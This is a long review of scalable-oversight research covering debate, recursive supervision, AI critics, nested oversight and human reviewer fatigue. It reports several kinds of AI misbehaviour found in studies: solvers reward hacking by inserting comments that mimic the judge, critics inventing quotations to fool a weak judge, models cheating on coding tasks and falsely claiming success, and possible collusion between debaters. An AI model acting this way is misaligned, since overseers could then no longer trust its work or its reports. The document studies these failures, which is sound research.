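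The pattern of people switching answers is better evidence that debate helped than the rise in accuracy is. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its members may have been unlucky the first time and would have improved just by answering again. If that were the only cause, people who started out right should have switched as often as people who started out wrong, as happened with consultancy. After a debate, people who started out wrong switched three times as often as people who started out right, so the debates must have given them some useful evidence.

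The final accuracy of 57.6% is still low, because an overseer who is wrong two times in five couldn't safely decide much alone. With only 92 judges, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 68%. People who started with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement. In one debate on supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so they had to weigh that fact against an opponent's confident denial that such aircraft had ever worked.

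Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they learned from a debate to another question. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. They got 58.4% right, close to the score of people who answered the debated question, but the sample was too small to rule out guessing.

Verdicts given with high confidence were right more often. Among people who had judged a debate on the question they answered, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But these confident verdicts were only 28% of the total. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who missed silent defects were almost as confident as those who fixed them, so confidence may be less informative when the overseer has to find the flaw without a debater pointing to it.

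Several features of the experiment make it easier than oversight at work. Participants chose between two statements and knew that one was right, whereas a developer reviewing a single code change doesn't know how many flaws it contains, if any. The debaters argued for positions the experimenters had assigned, and nobody had trained them to find arguments that fool people. Each participant also judged only one debate of at most 600 words, which takes under two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so the experiment can't show whether people would do as well on their fiftieth debate.

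### Several judges

Combining judges' verdicts helped more than having judges discuss them. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate but had not voted together. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the two methods differed by only two groups out of 72, so there is little reason yet to prefer weighted votes.

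Voting can't add much accuracy when individual judges are barely better than chance. If three independent judges are each right 58% of the time, their majority will be right 62% of the time. Voting also often failed to correct errors that the judges shared. When at least two of the three started with the false general belief, the weighted vote after the debate was right in only 44% of groups, compared with 86% when at least two started with the true one.

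In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers raised accuracy by three points, which could be chance, and confidence by five. A company that asked reviewers to talk until they felt sure would therefore get more confident answers, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

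### What AI judges do with a critic

Experiments with AI judges are cheaper and can use harder tasks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A strong model proposed a solution, another copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

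The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions.

The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one failed pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it, much as a person with automation bias would. Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

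Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judge gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases in the successful pairings. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. If this held for human judges, an overseer could read one objection and skip the rest, which would save more time than any change in how debaters take turns. However, people did not benefit from a single round in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, although arguments written by today's models may be better.

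### Letting the debaters agree

Debaters who must defend a fixed position can't admit that the other side is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two strong models that disagree look for the exact point that divides them, and each may adopt the other's answer. A weaker AI judge then reads the exchange. On 620 difficult questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

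The judge contributed very little to that result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the one judge that was checked accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. Always following the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the whole procedure. When both models settled on a wrong answer, the judge had no objection to read and nearly always accepted it.

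Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, and their method may be useful where that is true. It reduces the overseer's work by removing most of the decisions the overseer would otherwise make. If the models were trying to mislead, agreement between them would not be evidence that they were right. The method's advantage over debate was largest for the weakest judges, and stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

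### Training with debate

The experiments so far use debate to judge answers that already exist. Its proposers wanted to go further and train models on the verdicts, so that honesty would become the best way to win. As with training on people's ratings, the model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a model on an AI judge's verdicts. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. If six of the judge's eight votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers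 used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver for matching them.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Right answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the right answers, a small gain of two points. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its rewards kept rising. It learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks where nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when to stop training, so avoiding the later decline matters more than the two-point gain.

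Without a word limit, the critic learned to win by exploiting the judge's errors, which is known as judge hacking. Its messages grew longer, which the judge favoured, and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, but they warn that judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A limit may, however, keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

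Even with the limit, the critic wasn't an honest reviewer. It pointed out real gaps in the solutions, but it also quibbled over wording and used bold type and capital letters. When the experimenters weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought its accuracy almost back to what a normal judge had achieved with a single critique. Rebuttals may therefore help in training, at least with a weak judge, even though they added nothing when Elasky and colleagues only asked for verdicts.

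In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why a dishonest critic is not necessarily a failure. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate, so the critic can lie as long as its attacks make the solver more accurate. This argument depends on the judge resisting enough of the lies. They also point out that the method requires both players to try to win, since two misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

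Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI systems to judge the debates, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (short pieces of text) and people couldn't keep up. People would instead write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the design. Their audits would still have to catch an AI judge that had begun to reward the wrong things.

### Can an AI judge stand in for a person?

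Researchers use AI judges partly because they are cheap, but the comparisons made so far don't give a simple way to predict how people would do from how AI judges do. Human judges beat AI judges in every format that Khan and colleagues tested. Rahman and colleagues found the reverse when they told AI judges to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Those AI judges scored 78.5% after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. Because they made fewer mistakes than the people, they are a poor guide to which mistakes people will make.

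Human bias is especially hard to reproduce in AI judges. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold the same false general beliefs as some of their human participants. People with a false belief improved from 20% to 44% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The instructions may have caused some of the difference, because they required the model both to keep its assigned view and to change it for good reasons. A person who is wrong about supersonic aircraft has not heard of Concorde and can learn about it from the debate, whereas the model already had this information and was role-playing the false belief.

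Debate didn't reliably help AI judges, even when they weren't assigned beliefs. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could correct fewer mistakes and had more chances to mislead them.

The AI experiments don't include fatigue. The judge in the DeepMind experiment had no memory of the thousands of debates before each one. In the training without a critic, its responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and its checks became more superficial, as a tired reviewer's might. The judge itself hadn't changed, so the cause must have been the solutions it was reading. A person would face the same manipulative material and also tire. The closest thing to a tired judge in these experiments is the one with its reasoning turned off. The remedy for that judge was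 another round of argument, which would give a tired person more to read.

Judge hacking is the strongest reason for caution, because a debater learns the weaknesses of the judge it trains against. A word limit kept the critic from exploiting the AI judge's preference for long critiques. People may have other weaknesses, such as trusting a confident tone or favoring the side that fits what they already believe, and training debaters on human verdicts would reward finding and exploiting them. Testing this directly would take a lot of human time, since 10,000 verdicts would require over 1,800 hours at the average of 11 minutes per session in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

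## Does recursive supervision reduce the load on the human?

A person who judges a debate still has to read both sides. Recursive supervision is meant to save more of the person's time by giving most of the reading to AI assistants that people have already supervised on easier work.

Suppose a board member at an AI company has to decide whether a 300-page safety report justifies releasing a new model. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading the report takes eight hours, not including time to check any experiments. If assistants assess each of the ten chapters in 300 words, the board member can read the assessments in 12 minutes. The assessments save time only if the board member can rely on them without redoing the work behind them.

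### Two ways to judge a long report

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It applies the usual training on people's ratings in stages, with the assistants from each stage helping people to rate the next. For the safety report, the scheme could work like this:

1. The person rates assistants on jobs small enough to judge directly, such as checking a table against the raw data. The developer trains the assistants on those ratings.
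2. With help from these assistants, the person rates a more capable assistant that assesses whole chapters.
3. With help from the chapter assistants, the person rates a system that assesses the whole report.

The person has to make a judgement at every step. Checking a table is simple, but rating a chapter assessment means weighing what several assistants have found and deciding how much to trust them. Someone also has to choose in advance which kinds of assistant to train. An assistant that compares tables with data won't notice if the company left out an important test.

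Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate answers instead of earning high ratings. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Each round has three steps:

1. The person splits the question into smaller ones. "Does this report justify a release?" might become "Did the tests cover how people will use the model?" and nine others.
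2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers into one.
3. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer directly.

The next round starts with the improved model, which can handle larger sub-questions. If every question splits into ten, then after three rounds one answer from the model stands in for a tree of 1,111 questions (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000), which nobody works through. The person only splits one question at a time and combines its ten answers. Another model learns to imitate this work, so the person does it for only a sample of questions.

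The person still has to decide how to split a question, whether a piece is simple enough to answer directly, and how the answers fit together. Christiano and colleagues used a short program in place of the person, so they didn't test how well people do this. They trained a model on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and it learned to solve them almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers. So the training can work when the splitting is perfect, as it can be for a shortest path.

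### What gets lost between the pieces

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested this kind of splitting with people. It used the term "factored cognition" for a group solving a hard problem while each member sees only a small part of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought's researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was valid.

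The method exposed some false claims because participants spotted implausible steps in the arguments for them. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and the researchers called the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps. Missing context is a likely reason. For example, a quotation from a sarcastic review can look like praise to someone who hasn't read the rest.

Disagreement over individual steps causes many errors when the judgments are combined into a verdict on the whole argument. If an argument fails whenever any of its five steps is rejected, and people wrongly reject a valid step 15% of the time, they will reject 56% of sound arguments. If they judged each step more leniently, they would reject fewer sound arguments but accept more false ones.

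OpenAI tried something similar with models in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until it had a summary of the whole book. People could rate the work quickly without having read the book. The results were sensible, but they matched summaries written by people for only about 5% of the books, and many read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. Current models summarise far better, but a rater who compares a summary with the summaries below it still can't see what an earlier summary left out.

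A safety report is more vulnerable to this than a novel. Chapter 3 might report that the model never deceived its testers, and chapter 7 that it can often tell when it is being tested. Each chapter could pass its own review, and someone would have to think of comparing them to notice that the result in chapter 3 may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### AI critics

Much of the early evidence on AI assistance comes from critics, models that point out flaws in another model's work. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained one for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who saw its criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The paper also reports signs that models could detect flaws they left out of their criticisms, so work that draws few criticisms may still have many flaws.

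*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (Nat McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code. To train it, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described them. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's reviews to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and the critic caught more bugs than the human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

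The contractors therefore contributed mainly by dismissing false alarms, which also takes work. Suppose a critic helps a reviewer catch 25 more flaws in 1,100 code changes, but wrongly objects to 100 of the 1,000 sound ones. At ten minutes for each false alarm, the reviewer spends almost 17 hours dismissing them, or 40 minutes for each extra flaw caught. That is worthwhile if the flaws are serious, but it doesn't reduce the reviewer's load.

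Both critics are now outdated, and today's models find far more. Newer experiments have mostly used AI judges. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, critics helped only the judges that kept checking for themselves. Recchia and colleagues tested human judges and found no benefit from giving them a model's list of things to look into.

### How errors add up

In the safety report, suppose each of the ten chapters rests on ten claims. Someone or something has to judge 100 claims, ten chapters and the report as a whole, which makes 111 judgements. If each is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 111 are right is

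0.99¹¹¹ = 33%.

Not every mistake would change the verdict on the report, but two times in three there is at least one somewhere in the tree.

Independent errors are fairly easy to deal with. If three reviewers judge every item and the majority decides, the error rate per item falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the chance that all 111 judgements are right rises to 97%. This takes 333 judgements instead of 111, which adds little to the human's load if AI assistants make most of them.

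Taking a majority vote helps less when reviewers share systematic errors. Suppose half of the errors come from questions on which every reviewer makes the same mistake. The majority will get those questions wrong however many reviewers there are, so the chance that all the judgements are right can't rise above 57%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such errors, and so are models trained on the same people's ratings.

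Shared errors also weaken the checks that higher levels make on lower ones. Suppose a claim goes through three checks, each of which catches 80% of flaws. If the checks are independent, 0.8% of flaws get through. But if the same model does all three and can't detect one kind of flaw, which makes up 10% of the total, at least 10% of flaws get through. That is over twelve times as many, even if each check on its own still catches 80%.

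In recursive supervision, a human's mistake also affects more decisions than a board member's misjudgment of a report. When a person misjudges the work of a low-level assistant during training, the assistant learns the mistake and repeats it in every later task, including when it helps the person rate the next assistant.

### Are small steps safer?

Defenders of recursive supervision reply that a trusted model only has to supervise a successor slightly more capable than itself. Once people have reason to trust that successor, it supervises the next, so nobody has to supervise a vastly superior system directly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same hope for AI safety research, that the current model can do the work needed to make the next one safe if each gap in capability is small enough.

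Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and offer a way to estimate how often it would succeed. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and measure skill in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If the opponent leads by Δ points, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(Δ/400)).

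Equal players each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues found that a model's skill at an oversight game rises with its general ability only over a middle range. Below that range, the model is too weak to play at all, and above it, further ability makes no difference. They fitted a curve to this relationship for each of four games, then calculated how often nested oversight would succeed when the final system was 400 points ahead in general ability.

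| Game | Success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about hidden weaknesses in programs | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. These figures come from models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers may have changed, but the success rates in all four games are far below what anyone would want before releasing a dangerous system.

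The Elo formula also shows when small steps help. Suppose the 400-point gap is divided evenly into several steps, and the overseer has to win every one. The game may also favour the overseer, for instance because one clear mistake exposes the opponent, and this advantage works like extra points added to the overseer's rating.

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Success with no head start | With a 300-point head start | With a 600-point head start |
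|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 200 | 6% | 41% | 83% |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | 33% | 80% |
| 8 | 50 | 0.1% | 18% | 72% |

Without a head start, adding steps makes oversight less likely to succeed, because the overseer wins less than half the time and has to win at every step. With a head start, two steps work better than one, but eight work worse than two. Engels and colleagues likewise find that there is a best number of levels. The defenders' reply therefore requires both small gaps and a kind of oversight in which an overseer almost always beats an opponent of its own strength.

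This may be too pessimistic, because a company can examine a model many times before release, and one clear catch may be enough to stop the release. If an overseer wins 76% of the time and gets a second, independent try, the chance of winning at least once rises to 94%. But a second try by the same overseer is seldom independent, because an opponent that has found a trick can use it again.

All of this concerns games between AI models. A human overseer has no fixed rating, because the same person may be excellent at statistics and helpless at cryptography, and an opponent can choose where to hide the flaw. People also tire, which a single Elo score doesn't capture. Players in Mafia and Debate know that someone is trying to fool them, whereas an overseer at work may go months without meeting a dishonest model and has good reason to become less vigilant. Each generation of models can have a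 more capable overseer than the last, but the people who start the chain and must decide whether to believe its output stay about as capable as they were.

### Judgements that won't split

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated safety research could badly mislead people even if no model deliberately sabotages its overseers.

Their example is a company that uses AI agents to find out whether its next model is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The result is a single probability, drawn from many experiments. Some of the work, such as writing the code for an experiment, is "crisp", meaning that experts can reliably agree on whether it is right. Other work is "fuzzy", with no clear criteria for a good answer. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement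 errs in a consistent direction.

Splitting a fuzzy task tends to produce smaller fuzzy tasks. To judge the safety report, a person might have to answer "How relevant is this experiment, done on a small model trained to misbehave, to whether the new model is scheming?" Experts may disagree about that as much as about the whole report. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing schemes assume one person can judge each piece correctly. They accept that splitting still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody yet knows how often this is true of safety research.

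Putting the pieces back together is a separate difficulty, because evidence is correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless and the chance stays at 50%, the overall chance is about 10%, a hundred times higher. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

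A person could check all ten papers, find no mistakes, and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Having an agent pick out the most important papers to read doesn't solve the problem, because the person then has to trust the agent's choice, which is another fuzzy judgement.

Human scientists make correlated mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect mistakes in research done by AI to be harder to find. Training on human approval makes the remaining errors more likely to be ones that reviewers miss, agents that share training data tend to make the same mistakes, and there is far more output to check. Some arguments may also be too unfamiliar for anyone to follow.

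Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test would know from the filename what it was being tested for.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. A revealing file name is an odd error, but once someone has noticed it, a simple program can search for it in every later experiment. Errors that don't resemble human ones may be easier to catch with software than errors of interpretation. Bowkis and colleagues also give examples of AI errors but don't measure how often reviewers miss them compared with errors in human research. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts, but describe many current errors of this sort as relatively easy to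 catch.

Their best point against small steps is that feedback may come too late. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. But a company that wrongly concludes its next model is safe may discover the mistake only after releasing it, and by then that model may be helping to assess its own successor. A small gap between generations doesn't help if the assessment was wrong for unrelated reasons.

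### Can AI take over the judging?

If people can't supply enough good judgement, perhaps models can. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by asking models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers.

Even the 60% may overstate the models' ability. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. If all 19 had been guessing independently, there would have been roughly a 40% chance that at least one scored as high as Fable 5. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests its result isn't just luck. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

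Some of the models' mistakes had simple causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The researchers' disagreements with each other are a reason to be cautious about the 77%. Ten of them, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. The final test also leaves out pairs of proposals with similar scores, so the 77% describes how well researchers agree on the clearest cases.

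The recorded discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which more care or a good summary could fix. More often, they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models (23%), or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). Splitting the task into smaller questions would reveal these disagreements but wouldn't settle them.

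*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion. They had about 18 minutes for each set of three proposals, and then 12 minutes to discuss it. Even so, the scoring took around 90 hours of researchers' time and yielded 92 usable comparisons. At that rate, labels of this quality take far too much researcher time to produce in bulk for training a model.

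Models do much better when an experiment can show who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and scored the results. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted them, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about 30 times the cost.

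The difference is that Sherburn chose the problems and the measure of success in advance. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Anthropic describes work on reducing known failures, such as deception, as a natural testbed for automating safety research because many of these failures already have public benchmarks. It considers this work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures success, so the result doesn't depend on a reviewer who might approve it by mistake. But a benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving and whether a technique will keep working on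 smarter models, but that automating the measurable work could give them more time to do this. They might also have hundreds of well-run experiments to rely on.

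## Which measures make human oversight more reliable?

People still have to make some of the judgements, however much reading AI assistants take over, and employers can change the conditions people work in. Airports and hospitals have tested many of the possible measures, because they were looking for rare and serious errors long before anyone had to supervise an AI agent.

### Shifts and pace

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for 20 minutes before they must take a break or switch tasks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer shifts at an international airport. For four months, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. During the long shifts, screeners kept finding the same share of test threats unless they had to inspect many images per minute,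 in which case they sped up and found fewer threats as time went on. An earlier study the researchers cite found the same at more than 5.4 images a minute, with detection falling from 94% to 87% after half an hour.

Buser and colleagues suggest allowing shifts of 30 or 40 minutes. Their screeners could stop early if they felt tired, and the long shifts lasted only 35 minutes on average, so the results may not hold for people who have to keep going.

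Breaks can also increase false alarms. The English mammogram readers recalled fewer healthy women as a session went on, but recalled more again after a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that the difference between the start of a session and the 200th case would amount to 28,400 recalls a year in a programme that screens two million women. They argue that experts should choose the length of their own sessions.

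Pace may therefore matter more than hours for people who oversee agents. A developer who answers prompts from five agents can slow down only by keeping some of them waiting. Limiting the number of agents per person might help more than a compulsory break, but there seem to be no experiments on either measure in this group.

### Planting known errors

Many airports also show screeners fake threats. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Under EU rules, screeners who miss too many have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

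Planted targets can help people find real ones by making targets seem less rare. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched for two letters among similar shapes. Mixing 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary displays raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms. The planted displays made up a quarter of the students' work, which would be a lot of extra work for a busy reviewer. In another experiment, when all the planted targets were the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. Planting only encryption flaws may therefore help reviewers find encryption flaws but not other kinds.

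Planting errors may do no more than a second reader would to help people tell errors from correct work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested both methods on artificial images. Either two volunteers read each image, as in Australian breast screening, or one volunteer read it and used the time saved to read images with planted targets. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Volunteers then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing gain in their ability to tell targets from other shapes. Only 14 people did the first readings, so the experiments could have missed a small gain.

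An employer may still want this change if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes an easier way to produce it, which is to falsely tell people that they have missed targets. That might work in a laboratory, but staff who found out would have good reason to ignore all later feedback.

Planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with projected threats. About a third looked wrong, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners might learn to look for bad projections instead of weapons. Code reviewers could do the same if the planted flaws didn't resemble the agent's usual style. Someone would also have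 to make sure that every planted flaw was removed afterward.

Planted errors are most clearly useful for measuring how much a reviewer misses. If a reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors and finds 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, and the reviewer missed about eight. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and it requires many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used planting to measure how much people caught, but didn't test whether regular planting would make them catch more.

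### Saving review for what can't be undone

Another way to protect reviewers' attention is to request fewer reviews. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the deletion is a mistake, and a reviewer would catch 60% of such mistakes. If losing the folder would cost $50,000, a review saves $30 on average, which is well worth a minute of the reviewer's time. If the folder can be restored from a backup for $20, a review saves about a cent on average, which is not worth that minute.

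The arithmetic supports having people review only actions that are irreversible or very damaging, and Turan's model of reviewer fatigue also supports sending them fewer requests. The experimental evidence is weaker. In Yan's experiment, people who had set rules in advance got fewer prompts but still approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are high-stakes, even though an action's stakes can depend on what the agent did earlier.

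### Thinking before seeing the answer

An employer can also try to stop people from relying on the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

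| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a step meant to make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first more than tripled their success when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three ways of making people think first didn't differ significantly, so having them answer first has no proven advantage over making them wait.

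People's overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have done slightly worse when the advice was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on those questions. If these rates held for other systems, making people think first would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. It could still be worthwhile if the AI's mistakes are serious, but as the AI improves, it will look worse to an employer who measures only average accuracy.

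Participants also gave their lowest ratings to the designs that did most to keep them from following wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with the extra step on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. People who enjoy such thinking and people who don't improved about equally at finding the ingredient to remove.

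### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations often make an AI's advice more persuasive without helping people notice when it is wrong. In the meal experiment, participants who were immediately shown an explanation picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. Some of them also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, which made no significant difference. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found no significant effect of either explanations or displayed confidence on how well people and AI did together.

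Clearer information about an agent's work can have a similar result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that lists what a task requires and what a computer-operating agent has assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Saving time is useful, but an overseer who is more confident and no more accurate may stop checking too soon.

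### Evidence instead of verdicts

Google DeepMind has studied how AI can help the people who rate its models' answers. In *Scalable Oversight*, an early talk on this work, Bridgers (2024) explained that an assistant can improve raters' average accuracy while making them less accurate on the cases the assistant gets wrong. The aim was to improve average accuracy without causing these extra errors.

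Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Human raters and an AI fact-checker that searched the web each judged whether the sentences were accurate. The researchers ran the AI 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When 62% or fewer agreed, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of several human raters.

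| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People did worse than the AI overall but better on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence (71.3% against 60.5%). Dividing the sentences between people and the AI therefore worked better than using either alone.

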